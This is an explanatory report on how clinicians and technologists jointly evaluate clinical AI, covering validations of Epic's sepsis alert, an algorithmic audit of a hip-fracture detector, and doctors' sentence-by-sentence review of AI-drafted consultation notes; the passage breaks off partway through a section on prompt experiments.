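# Patient-centred safeguards for clinical AI: how clinicians and technologists jointly evaluate AI outputs

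## What clinicians and technologists each check, and what makes a safeguard patient centred

Clinical AI is software that learns patterns from medical data and applies them to patient care. Hospitals and clinics use it to estimate who is about to become seriously ill, mark suspicious areas on scans, write up consultations, suggest treatment and answer patients' questions. An output is anything such a system produces for a clinician or a patient. Clinicians (doctors, nurses, pharmacists) can judge what would happen to the patient if someone acted on an output. Technologists (engineers, data scientists, statisticians) can find out why the system produced it, how often it produces similar ones, and whether the same fault will come back.

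The work does not divide cleanly between clinicians and technologists. A figure that looks purely technical, such as a system's accuracy, can depend on a clinical question, such as when a doctor first suspected an infection. This was true of a sepsis alert that the software company Epic Systems supplies to hundreds of American hospitals.

### How an output reaches a patient

Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, reviews uses of AI from reading mammograms to planning discharges. Five kinds of AI output cover most of the ways these uses can harm a patient.

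A risk score estimates the chance of a bad outcome, and it usually affects a patient's care through an alert to a nurse or doctor. A sick patient goes unmonitored if the score is too low, and if it is too high, staff attend to a patient who doesn't need them and may give unnecessary antibiotics. An image finding is a mark or label on an X-ray, scan or photograph. Missing a fracture can send a patient home with an untreated broken bone, and marking one that isn't there can lead to unnecessary scans or treatment.

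Errors in notes take longer to cause harm. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers, notes or advice in ordinary language, may draft the record of a consultation. If the draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, the danger comes later, when someone who didn't hear the conversation prescribes for the patient. A recommendation, such as a drug and a dose, can become an order with one click. Software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient is called clinical decision support, a term that also covers most risk scores and image findings.

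A chatbot's message can reach a patient without a clinician ever seeing it, even if it tells someone with sudden loss of vision to wait until Monday. Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Effectiveness of AI-Powered Systems in Patient Counseling, Education, and Management*, argue that AI output for patients needs a different standard of evaluation, because patients have to understand it and it must not delay their care.

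With the other four kinds, the clinician in the middle may not be a reliable safeguard, because clinicians are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experimenters have measured this bias in doctors. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a clinician's guide from August 2026, describes people deferring to the algorithm even where their own judgement would have been right.

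### Technical validation, with one alert worked through

Technical validation means measuring how a system behaves on defined data. The usual measurements are accuracy, calibration (whether about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill), stability (whether the same input gives the same output) and performance by patient group. Developers usually start with data from the hospitals where they built the system, and those results almost always overstate how well it performs. External validation tests the system on data from patients at other sites.

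Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) cites Epic's chief executive as saying that the company's record software serves 54% of American patients. The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside that software and gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. At Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, the operations committee chose 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

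In 2021 a Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation of the model. The team went back over 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%, and the system raised an alert in 18%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the two figures that matter most. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that triggered an alert, was 33%. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12%. Percentages with different denominators are hard to hold in the head together, so it helps to turn them into counts per 1,000 hospital stays, rounded so that they add up:

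| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| All stays | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

So staff would answer 181 alerts to find 22 patients with sepsis, and another 44 would develop it without any alert. False alarms like the other 159 lead to alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings because too many are unimportant or wrong. The benefit is also smaller than the 22 detected cases suggest, because all but about 5 of those patients received timely antibiotics anyway.

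The team also reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In its own documents, Epic had put the figure between 0.76 and 0.83.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use, and that a threshold of 6 was low. It said that this threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. The objection to the threshold is fair for the 12% figure, but it doesn't apply to the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

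In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the disagreement to how the two sides defined sepsis and its onset, not to an error in Epic's arithmetic. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model built that way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at about the time they recognise it.

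### What has happened to the alert since

Those numbers are largely out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022. The first version is a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record. The second combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% under version 1. That is a real improvement, but about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients were still false alarms.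 Catching one case that would begin within the next 12 hours required handling 21 to 35 alerts.

The score needed to reach that 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The test also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

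According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

A correct sepsis alert helps little if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem for version 1 using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The team included computer scientists, a nurse and practising physicians, and its method needed all of them. Clinicians know that an order for a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids may mean that somebody already suspects sepsis, and engineers can use the time of each order to exclude every later score.

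The team calculated the AUROC three times. It was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge. It fell to 0.62, close to the 2021 result, with only the scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, no better than chance, with only the scores from before the first of those orders. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from inputs that recorded clinicians' suspicion, a fault known as label leakage.

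Leakage explains only part of the drop, because less patient data is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less. Version 2 seems to have fixed the worst of the problem. Its AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first sign of clinical suspicion.

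Even an early alert may not change treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, an October 2026 review, summarises a randomised rollout of a septic-shock warning in which 39.0% of patients received early sepsis treatment with the warning visible and 38.9% without it. Other trials had better results, including a Thai hospital trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an August 2026 review. In that trial, a real-time alert raised the share of sepsis patients on antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the models' accuracy alone.

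### What single cases hide

A clinician at the bedside sees too few alerts to know how often they are correct. Suppose 12% of sepsis alerts are correct and a nurse answers eight of them. There is about a 36% chance that none of those patients has sepsis, so the nurse may decide that the alert is useless while a colleague on the next ward trusts the same software. Missed cases are even harder to notice, because when a patient has no alert, nobody has a reason to review the software.

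Differences between groups of patients also need to be measured. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. Under the definition of sepsis that researchers use most, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The gap is probably because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended in discharge, and those patients are easy to rank low. But a ward alert is meant for the admitted patients. The overall AUROC also varied from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis.

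A system's performance can also drift, or change after launch, because patients, practice, data or the model changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Nurses at Michigan had complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, well before anyone had published the count. The count then showed the scale of the increase across the 24 hospitals, where the share of patients with a daily alert had more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been right.

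### The parts of a joint review

In a joint review, clinicians and technologists examine the same outputs, agree on what went wrong and decide what to change. Hospitals vary in how thoroughly they do this. A full review has nine parts.

The group first agrees on the intended use, which specifies who will see the output, which patients it concerns, and what that person should do next. Epic's dispute with the Michigan researchers was partly about this. A positive predictive value of 12% can't be judged good or bad until someone has written down whether the alert is for a rapid response team or a busy ward doctor.

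The next step is to draw a sample of outputs. The sample has to include patients for whom the system raised no alert, or the 44 cases it misses in every 1,000 stays will go undetected. It also needs enough patients from each group that might fare differently.

The reviewers then need an error taxonomy, an agreed list of the ways an output can be wrong. Most taxonomies separate errors of commission (stating or recommending something wrong or harmful) from errors of omission (leaving out something the patient's care needed). For text, reviewers also look for hallucinations, which are statements that the source record or conversation does not support. They use a harm scale to record harm severity, meaning how badly a patient could be hurt if somebody acted on the output. An error count alone can mislead, because a note with five invented but trivial details can be safer than a note that omits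 one allergy.

At least two people should rate each output without seeing each other's answers. Inter-rater agreement is how often they give the same rating, but the raw percentage can mislead. If two doctors each called 90% of outputs safe at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from actual agreement, then dividing by one minus chance agreement. If the two doctors agree on 90% of outputs, kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%. Because doctors' time is expensive, some teams instead use an automated grader, an AI model that scores another model's outputs. Somebody then has to compare the grader's scores with doctors' scores.

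Once the ratings are in, technologists lead the search for the cause, though they may need clinicians' help. It took clinical knowledge, for example, to see that a blood culture order shows a clinician already suspected infection. After the fix, the system is retested on cases that were not used to make it. If the system scores live patients, the retest can run in shadow mode, as at Mass General Brigham. The software then processes live patient data and records its outputs without showing them to the treating clinician.

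The last part is a named person who can stop the system. Michigan's pause in 2020 came three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. It depended on nurses having someone to complain to and on someone having the authority to act. Without such a person, an alert can keep going off even after a thorough review has reported on it.

### What makes a safeguard patient centred

The US Institute of Medicine set out the established definition of patient-centred care in 2001: care that respects and responds to the individual patient's preferences, needs and values, and in which those values guide clinical decisions. Writers on clinical AI use the term more loosely. Aldosari applies it to healthcare as a whole, alongside "efficient" and "accessible". Alharbi and colleagues count satisfaction, usability and safety as patient-centred outcomes.

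A working definition has to be narrower if it is to rule anything out. A safeguard is patient centred, for present purposes, if it passes at least one of three tests:

- It judges outputs by their effect on the patient.
- It gives the patient information, choice or redress.
- Somebody has tested it by outcomes that patients experience, such as survival, complications, or days at home.

A higher alert threshold set only to reduce the number of alerts nurses receive meets none of these tests. The same change meets the test of judging effects on patients if the hospital first works out which patients would lose their warning and what would happen to them. This makes the definition of patient-centred a broad one, since a harm scale also meets that test even though the patient may never hear of it. Telling patients that an AI drafted their message, letting them refuse it, or giving them a way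 to have an error corrected comes closest to what the Institute of Medicine meant by the term. Outcome testing is the most demanding, because a safeguard can seem sensible to every clinician and engineer and still not help patients.

### How seldom anyone measures patient outcomes

Reviews from 2026 agree that such testing is scarce. The starkest count is in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, an April review of 20 studies, none of which measured patients' health. Thirteen measured processes such as time to diagnosis, four documented what clinicians did with the AI's advice, and three measured only technical accuracy. Small budgets are unlikely to explain every omission, since two of the studies each enrolled more than 25,000 people in working clinics, where following up patients was feasible.

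Eye care has a similar gap. Alharbi and colleagues found 39 studies of AI for counselling and educating patients. Researchers commonly rated the accuracy and readability of the AI's text, often written in reply to simulated questions, but reported trust, adherence and safety inconsistently. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found a live or prospective evaluation in only 8 of the 20 studies that reported evaluation results. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, which covers several specialties, attributes the limited evidence on deaths to how common retrospective designs are.

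*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (October 2026) covers ten studies. Two were trials that assessed outcomes important to patients, and neither showed a benefit.

The most hopeful results again come from sepsis. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) compares Epic's model with TREWS, an alert that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. TREWS was associated with lower mortality, and Mirugwe credits much of that association to the collaboration, while granting that the two systems differ in other ways. The mortality evidence is also not randomised, so the patients who did better may have differed from the rest in ways unrelated to the alert.

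A randomised result from a single hospital is easier to trust. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a study of 598 patients in which emergency staff received an early warning flag and a pharmacist was notified automatically. Median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next 28 days, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Because the flag and the notice were tested together, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the software and how much from the pharmacist.

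## The audit of a hip-fracture detector

Trials that follow patients are slow and expensive, and regulators have let developers sell many clinical AI systems without one. Hospitals therefore need another way to find a system's faults before they affect patients. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for working out how a particular AI system fails and what each failure would do to a patient. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), published the same day, applies this procedure to software that looks for hip fractures on X-rays.

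Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Adelaide radiologist, carried out that audit. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) describes it as a shift from measuring how well a model performs to finding its worst mistakes. Strange mistakes can be expected because a network in training picks up anything that predicts the label, while radiologists look for features that make anatomical sense. For example, a skin-cancer system might learn to recognise the surgeon's pen marks around a mole. Liu and colleagues count a correct answer reached that way as an error, because the system is likely to fail on moles without the marks.

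They adapted the procedure from one that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues designed in 2020 for organisations auditing their own AI. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. The medical version divides the work between developers, who can change the system, and users such as hospital staff, who can only decide where and how to use it.

### The detector against the radiologists

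Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture don't get a diagnosis from their first X-ray, mainly because some fractures are hard to see. A delayed diagnosis can lead to a longer hospital stay and a higher risk of death. The Adelaide team trained a deep-learning system on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, of which 4,861 showed a fracture. The system is a many-layered network that learns visual features from labelled examples.

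The main test used 400 hips, half of them fractured, from emergency patients whose images had not been used to develop the detector. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the same images on diagnostic-quality screens without clinical notes. The detector's AUROC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At its chosen threshold, the detector caught 95.5% of the fractures, missing nine, and correctly cleared 99.5% of the other hips, with one false alarm. No doctor in the study did better on either measure.

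The comparison was slightly unfair to the radiologists. They could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture" or one of two uncertain answers that called for more imaging, and the team counted only "definitely fracture" as positive. That scoring suits a tool meant to avoid extra scans, but a radiologist who suspects a fracture and orders a scan hasn't missed it. When the team also counted equivocal fracture answers as positive, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985, cutting the detector's lead from 0.025 to 0.009. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that this second scoring method doesn't reflect clinical practice either.

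Half the hips in the test set were broken, a far higher proportion than an emergency department sees, so the team also ran the detector on 4,577 emergency images, 14% of which showed a fracture. Sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity 99.1%, meaning the detector found roughly 605 fractures, missed 35 and raised 35 false alarms. Compared with a sepsis alert that is wrong seven times out of eight, the detector looks ready for use.

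### Scoping and mapping

In the scoping stage, the auditors write down the intended use and the intended impact. The developer defines the use because it knows what the evidence supports. Clinicians are better placed to define the impact, which depends on the local service. The hip detector's intended use was to find fractures in the upper thigh bone, after which the patient would be admitted under the orthopaedic team, with further imaging if necessary. Its intended impact was faster admission and surgery, fewer unnecessary scans and, eventually, better health. Clinicians also name any outcome that must never happen, as hospitals do with surgery on the wrong limb.

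During mapping, engineers trace each image from the scanner to the score, including every processing step and exclusion, and disclose what they know about gaps in the training data. Clinicians trace what happens to the patient before and after the output. They know which existing checks might catch a mistake, what would happen if none did, and which patients are likely to have unusual images.

Metal implants show why both accounts matter. The detector can't assess a hip with metalwork in it, so the team excluded 18,981 of 69,344 hip images, or 27%. The share among emergency patients may differ, since these images came from the whole hospital. An engineer can see the exclusion as a sorting step, which other AI models perform automatically, but for an emergency doctor it means that people with an old hip repair get no answer from the software. Somebody then has to make sure nobody reads a missing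 result as "no fracture".

### Ranking the ways a system can fail

During mapping, the team also begins the failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from engineering. The team lists the ways a system could fail and scores each one for severity, likely frequency, and detection, meaning how likely staff are to notice the failure before it does harm. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first. Clinicians supply most of the severity scores, while engineers can estimate frequency from test data. Both groups are needed to score detection, because it depends on the software's own checks and on what ward staff would notice.

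The hip audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and an occurrence of 4 meant several times a day. Here are two failures with invented scores, using the same scale for detection, where 4 means that staff would probably not notice in time:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Severity × occurrence | Detection | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
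| Missed fracture, patient sent home | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| False alarm, unnecessary scan | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The unnecessary scan ranks above a failure that could kill someone if the score includes only severity and occurrence. Adding detection reverses the order, because the scan itself corrects the false alarm. Oakden-Rayner's audit left detection out on the grounds that staff would struggle to notice most of the failures, so their detection scores would have been nearly identical. That is reasonable if the scores would have been that close, since multiplying every failure's score by the same number doesn't change the order.

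A deeper problem is that the scores are ranks, and multiplying them treats them as quantities. An occurrence score of 1 meant at most once in six months. A failure that occurs three times a day occurs about 550 times in six months, yet it scores only 4. Nor has anybody shown that a catastrophe is four times as bad as a minor failure. A one-point disagreement between two sensible teams could reverse the ranking. Liu and colleagues warn that the product does not measure safety and should not be used to set a cut-off for acceptable risk. They use it to decide what to examine first. Even for that purpose, it would be wise to examine every failure with a severity of 4, whatever its product.

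### Collecting the evidence and testing it

Artefact collection means gathering the documents, data and software needed for the tests. Engineers provide a description of each dataset, a diagram of the data's path, earlier test results and a way to run the model on new cases. The hospital provides its own patient data, incident reports and staff feedback. The complete training data is less important than it may seem, because a network can make almost no errors on the images it was trained on and still do badly on new ones. The hip-fracture auditors had the model, the test images and the design documents, but a hospital auditing a commercial product can rarely inspect the code.

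Liu and colleagues divide testing into three parts: exploratory error analysis, subgroup testing and adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, engineers alter inputs or pick difficult ones to see what makes the system fail. The hip audit relied on error analysis and subgroup testing.

Subgroup testing starts with obvious characteristics, such as age and sex, then moves to groups that only a clinician would think of. Liu and colleagues describe a system for finding a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the system worked best on patients whose doctors already knew about the condition. Engineers could compute the subgroup figures only after someone with medical knowledge thought to label the drains.

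For the hip detector, Oakden-Rayner defined the fracture types in advance by location and displacement (how far the broken pieces had moved apart). The team reported no obviously aberrant behaviour, but the result for the subtlest fractures deserved more attention than it got. The detector's AUROC on these was 0.964 and the radiologists' was 0.982, and this was the only group of any kind in which the radiologists did better. The difference matters because hard-to-see fractures were the main reason for building the detector, but there were only nine of them, so it could easily be chance.

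*KAISEN* (2026), which tests audit methods on synthetic data with known disparities, gives three possible explanations when an audit finds no disparity: there is none, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends that subgroup audits report their statistical power and adjust for the number of comparisons. Even then, a gap between groups is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove bias. Alastair Denniston, a senior author of the audit method, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI in health* that the method should help make AI "safe for all" and not just safe on average. But some groups are never analysed. The Adelaide team had no data on race or ethnicity, so it couldn't check whether the hip detector was safe for all racial and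 ethnic groups.

### The errors underneath

In exploratory error analysis, which has no list to work from, a radiologist, Oakden-Rayner, looked for common features in all ten of the detector's errors and noticed that abnormal bones recurred. Oakden-Rayner then reviewed the 400 images to label every such case, including those the detector had got right, and found six. They had either a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the joint) or Paget's disease, a disorder that distorts the structure of bone. The detector was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50% against 2.5% overall. The three errors were two missed fractures and the detector's only false alarm.

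Three errors in six cases are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The group was also singled out only after someone noticed it among the errors, so any significance test would overstate the evidence. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept this and say that they were looking for possible failures and do not claim to have measured them. That seems reasonable by the usual standards for exploratory work, provided that someone later collects enough cases of abnormal hips to test whether the failures are real.

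Surprisingly, the detector also missed a fracture in which the bone had moved well out of place, which a person would find easy to see. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced the detector suggested that it relied on the inner edge of the femoral neck, part of a curve called Shenton's line that radiologists also use, and took little account of the outer edge. In this patient, the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible unbroken curve on the inside, which may explain the miss. The team was cautious about this explanation because heat maps are unreliable and there was only one such case.

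The subgroup results did not reveal this miss, since the AUROC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. A fracture can fall below the alert threshold even when the ranking is perfect.

The audit combined clinical and engineering knowledge, but its error review relied on one radiologist, who had also helped to plan the study, defined the fracture types and labelled the data. No second reader repeated the judgements, so there is no measure of inter-rater agreement.

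### The threshold at Stanford

The most serious problem came from the external validation that ran alongside the audit. On 81 hip images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, the detector's AUROC was 0.980, statistically indistinguishable from the Adelaide result, but its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. It missed 10 of 40 fractures, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that this would make the detector unusable there.

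The team had set the threshold to 0.62 using Adelaide data, so that the detector would match the best radiologist's sensitivity. Catching more than 95% of the Stanford fractures would have required a threshold of 0.0001. At that setting, the detector found 97.4% of them and wrongly flagged about one in eight healthy hips. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose the new threshold using the same 81 images.

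Oakden-Rayner's thesis does not explain the shift and describes the stable AUROC as surprising, but the two are mathematically compatible. If scores were uniformly lower on Stanford's images, fractures would still rank above healthy hips, but many fractures would fall below the 0.62 threshold. Engineers would need to investigate why the scores fell. As with the sepsis alert, each hospital would have to find its own threshold.

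### Reflection and follow-up

In the last stage, the auditors compare the results with the intended use and decide what to change. Engineers can retrain the model on more examples of the cases it gets wrong, move the threshold or narrow the stated use. Clinicians can add a human check, or stop using the system for certain patients or altogether. The two groups can agree beforehand on a hard stop, a minimum level of performance below which the hospital withdraws the system immediately. The audit ends with a written report and a date for the next one.

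The proposed response to the hip detector's apparent failure on abnormal bones was to monitor such cases and, if the failure proved real, to exclude deformed hips from the intended use. Exclusion works only if someone can recognise those patients before the software reads the image. Liu and colleagues also worry that excluding a group could create a two-tier service in which its members get worse care.

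A skin-cancer screening service in England uses similar exclusions. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers the first three months of referrals assessed by a system called DERM at a hospital department in the North West. The exclusions covered patients under 18, patients with four or more lesions, and lesions that were ulcerated, larger than 2.3 cm, hidden by hair or tattoos, or on the palms, soles or genitals. Whether this disadvantages anyone depends largely on how long the excluded patients wait for a dermatologist.

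DERM was also the first system chosen for a trial run of the audit in a working service. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) sets out a plan for clinical teams and the manufacturer to apply the audit together at University Hospitals Birmingham. The plan includes interviewing participants about whether the audit helped them detect and report safety problems. The method needs this evidence most, since the hip example came from the detector's own developers.

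### Judging the model as part of a wider practice

An audit of a model may evaluate the wrong thing. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, argue that an AI tool does nothing for patients by itself, just as a drug helps only at a certain dose, on a certain schedule and in certain patients. They call the tool plus the knowledge and practices around it an "intervention ensemble", and argue that hospitals should evaluate the whole ensemble. It has six elements: the use case, the task and its outcome, the performance threshold, performance across groups of patients, the limits of use, and monitoring. They support this with research on Sepsis Watch, another sepsis warning system, whose success depended heavily on nurses persuading other staff to respond.

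The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Melissa McCradden also co-wrote the audit method, and the 2023 paper cites the hip detector's trouble with abnormal bones as an example of what clinicians need to know. The audit's scoping and mapping stages already cover the use case, the care pathway and the limits of use.

But the hip tests all used stored images, and nobody recorded what an emergency doctor did with the detector's answer. A doctor would probably overrule the software if it missed an obviously displaced fracture, although automation bias means they might not. Missing a subtle fracture that the doctor also can't see is more dangerous, because nothing prompts a second look. The network's most bizarre error, missing displaced fractures, may therefore do less harm than missing subtle ones, but only a study of doctors using the detector could settle this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues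 said they intended to run a randomised trial next.

McCradden and colleagues, who make the ensemble argument, acknowledge that they haven't tested whether using their framework improves anything. Their main example, IDx-DR, screens for diabetic eye disease. It had 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity in its trial, but they found no direct evidence on patients' outcomes and no published plan for monitoring it.

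### Early live evaluation and single cases

After a system has been tested on stored images and before a large trial, a small study with real clinicians and patients can show whether it is safe in use and how people work with it. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation* (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a guideline on what such studies must report. Vasey and colleagues developed it through two rounds of surveys, with 123 and then 138 experts, and a 16-person consensus meeting. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. It sets no minimum standard for the system itself, so a study can meet every item and still describe a bad system.

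According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the experts left out interpretability because a system may be clinically valuable without it, and users' trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. They disagreed about changing the system during a study. This matters for joint review because if engineers correct the threshold halfway through, later patients benefit but the results no longer come from a single system.

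Once a system is in routine use, a review can also begin with one patient's case. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) borrow the format of the meetings where surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Frontline staff record what the AI produced, what a safe output would have been and what they did next. Investigators add the model version and the logs if they can get them. The group then classifies the trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action, and assigns the action an owner and a deadline.

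In one of the five illustrative cases, an AI tool accepted a record that listed methotrexate as a daily drug, though the patient should have taken it weekly. The remedies went well beyond the model and included an automatic check on dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications across the five cases, but both had helped create the framework. Reviewers who didn't design the categories may agree less often.

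## Checking AI-written consultation notes sentence by sentence

AI scribes, also known in British documents as ambient scribes or ambient voice technology, draft consultation notes from a recording of the doctor and patient talking. Each note contains dozens of statements, any of which could be wrong, and may also omit something important. A fracture detector, by contrast, gives one answer per image, and later scans can show whether it was right. The usual automatic scores for text measure how closely the wording matches an expert's version, so dropping the word "no" may barely change a note's score even if it reverses the meaning.

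In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes sentence by sentence against the conversations they summarised. The framework consists of an error taxonomy, experiments on how the model is instructed, a harm assessment, and an annotation platform called CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI). All seven authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, and the first instructions they tested came from that product.

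### How the doctors labelled errors

The conversations came from PriMock, a public set of mock primary care consultations. A 2023 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, wrote a note from each transcript. The team recruited 50 doctors and assigned two to each note. The doctors looked for evidence in the transcript for every sentence of the note, and labelled any sentence without evidence a hallucination. Then they read every sentence of the transcript and labelled it an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

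The taxonomy has four types of hallucination. Suppose a patient who smokes describes a cough and a sore knee, and says they have no allergies. In the note, "Chest X-ray ordered" would be a fabrication if nobody mentioned an X-ray. "Has allergies" would be a negation, because it contradicts a fact from the conversation. "Cough due to smoking" would be an error of causality if the doctor never made that link, and "cough medicine for the knee" would be a contextual error, which mixes unrelated topics. The taxonomy sorts omissions by what is missing: the current problem, the patient's history (including medicines and allergies), or the explanation and plan.

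CREOLA shows reviewers the text they are checking and highlights the closest matching sentences in the other document. Doctors had to pass a test on the method before starting, and earned £5 per note. Paying two doctors for each of 450 notes would come to about £4,500, which is cheap for a clinical study. But an average note had 29 sentences and its transcript 110, so the flat fee gave doctors a reason to read quickly. Asgari and colleagues do not report inter-rater agreement, so it is hard to judge how consistent the labels were.

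### What they found, and where

Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors judged 84 of these (44%) to be major. The hallucinations consisted of 82 fabrications, 56 negations, 33 contextual errors and 20 errors of causality. Of the 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) were omissions, and 286 of those (17%) were major.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect care, which is true of individual errors. But major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so a note was more likely to have a major omission. The headline rates obscure this because they have different denominators. The hallucination rate is per sentence of the note, while the omission rate is per sentence of the conversation, which was nearly four times as long.

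Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which tells the patient and other clinicians what to do next. Asgari and colleagues report 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These percentages give whole numbers of errors only if they are shares of all 191 hallucinations, so the plan probably contained about 40 of the 84 major ones. Most negations were also in the plan, where a reader who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true. Among major omissions, 55% concerned the current problem, 35% the patient's history, and 10% the explanation and plan.

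### From doctors' labels to a new prompt

A prompt is the written instruction that a model receives with the transcript. Each of the 18 experiments tested one set-up on 25 transcripts, and the team used the doctors' labels to help decide what to try next.

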